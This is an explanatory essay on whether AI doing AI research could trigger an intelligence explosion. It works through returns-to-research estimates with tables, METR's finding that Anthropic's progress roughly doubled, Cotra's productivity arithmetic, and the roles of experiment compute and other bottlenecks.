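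Chalmers argues that machines will pass any level of intelligence if each exceeds the last by a fixed amount. This is certain only if ordinary numbers are the right measure of intelligence. If intelligence is measured in ordinals, a series of machines at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on can improve by the same step forever without reaching ω. Alexander imagines a master machine that designs better and better machines forever, all less intelligent than itself.

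### The feedback loop in numbers

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., September 2026) warned that fully automating this work could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August AI completed 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites another figure from the paper, that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

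One argument for an explosion depends on the ability to copy AI. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and training a new researcher takes years. Once an AI can do the work of a top researcher, a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on chips it already has, and improve them all at once by updating the model.

How fast this would accelerate depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done to date doubles. Dong Jing reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that the central estimates for three areas of AI research range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

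If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times (2^(1/1.2)) as much research as the last. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes only 0.89 times (1.78 ÷ 2) as long.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times |
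| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times |

Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. In the growth equation, these estimates correspond to an exponent p of about 1.2 to 1.5. According to Dong, Chan and colleagues calculate that with full automation and similar returns, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take roughly five weeks.

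This calculation accounts for Thorstad's objection about harder ideas, since the second column measures rising difficulty. It deals less well with bottlenecks, because the table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, even with no more chips for their experiments.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

People have made very different forecasts from the rise from 1 to 26 percent, because two figures alone fit many curves. The share would reach 100 percent around November 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month, but in October 2026 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a forecast by the researcher Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

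Narayanan, who also doubts that AI can do much better than people at forecasting, thinks the data do not show this. He distinguishes between handing tasks to AI, automating the whole process, and making progress faster. He compares AI research with software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off, and companies still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that somebody can specify. People would be left with the work between those tasks, which nobody knows how to specify and which would remain a bottleneck.

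He also worries that if everyone uses similar AI models, individual scientists may produce more while their ideas become more alike, slowing science as a whole.

The comparison with software engineering is useful but not exact. A company may struggle to tell whether customers like a new feature, whereas AI researchers get quick scores from tests on small models. Such clear results make it easier to hand a whole line of research over to AI, but also to raise scores without making a model more useful, which is one of Narayanan's concerns.

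The share of work that AI automates is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26 percent of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish only 1.35 times as fast. For AI to have sped up research by much more, it would also have to greatly help people with the other 74 percent.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress itself. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth over the preceding 19 months. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice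 as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

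Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, along with the fact that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they expected to.

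The choice of AI models also affects the result. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, with progress at about the same pace before and after, but that reading no longer works once the company's unreleased models are included. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it adds other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

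Even if the pace of progress has doubled, one doubling can't show whether faster progress leads to still faster progress. The data so far fit both a constant pace and continued doubling. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress. If it doubles again each year, from two to four to eight times the old rate, they will bring 14 years' worth.

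### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In Cotra's calculation, progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each used to supply half, and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

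Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, according to the formula

pace of software progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, making software progress twice as fast takes four times the labor, and three times as fast takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labor keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff say informally that it makes them about 12 times as productive.

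For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do much more than complete 26 percent of the work. People would have to finish the remaining 74 percent in a tenth of the original total time, which means working more than seven times as fast. That may be possible when AI writes the code and analyzes the results, but the staff's own estimate is weak evidence for it. Such impressions can be unreliable, as they were for the programmers who thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down.

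Cotra takes the doubling of progress as given and infers a tenfold speedup. Skeptics can also reason in the opposite direction. Someone who finds a tenfold speedup hard to believe has a reason to doubt that progress has doubled, or that AI is the main cause. This is one reason careful people can interpret the same report so differently.

They also disagree about what would count as a warning. Anthropic has said it may soon reach its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

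### What AI research is short of

More intelligence would greatly speed up AI research only if the research is limited by thinking. Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky disagreed. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast if researchers thought a thousand times faster, but at most five times as fast if computers were a thousand times faster. Cotra's formula would give about 32 times in both cases, roughly the square root of 1,000. But Yudkowsky was writing in 2017, when AI companies trained far smaller models.

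The same estimates of r that lead to an explosion when only labor matters lead to a gradual slowdown under Cotra's formula, in which experiments matter just as much. Suppose AI does all the research and a company's chips for experiments stay the same. Doubling the AI's efficiency doubles its labor but speeds up research by only 41 percent. If r is 1.9, the next doubling takes 1.44 times as much research, and so 1.02 times as long. If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.26 times as long.

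Companies can soften this by buying more chips, and more efficient software lets researchers run many experiments with less computing power. If twice the efficiency also meant twice as many experiments, the pace would double again and the explosion would return. But researchers still need some very large and expensive training runs to test whether ideas that work on small models also work on large ones. The history of AI doesn't show how much this matters, because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together.

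METR's result is some evidence that experiments are not yet a hard limit on the pace of research. If they were, help with thinking and programming could not have doubled it. This inference depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the result doesn't show how much further AI could speed up research before the supply of chips held it back.

Long chains of deduction are probably not what AI research lacks most. Researchers rarely prove that a new training method will work; they test it, because nobody knows how to deduce what a network with billions of adjustable numbers will learn. AI's new methods for multiplying matrices look like an exception, since training a model is largely matrix multiplication, but the savings may disappear at the sizes companies use.

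The ability to relate many things at once could be more useful. Suppose a team has to make ten choices about how to train a model, each with two options. There are 1,024 combinations, and testing each for a day would take almost three years. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11 runs, including one with no changes, but doesn't show how the choices affect one another. Testing every pair as well takes 56 runs in total, but still misses interactions among three or more choices. An AI that could work out those interactions by reasoning from a few dozen small runs would save most of the computing power needed to test every combination.

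This is the most direct way a gap between AI and extended humans could contribute to an explosion, but it would work only if small runs contain enough information to predict large ones. Where they don't, even an AI that could relate a thousand variables at once would have to wait for the large run to finish.
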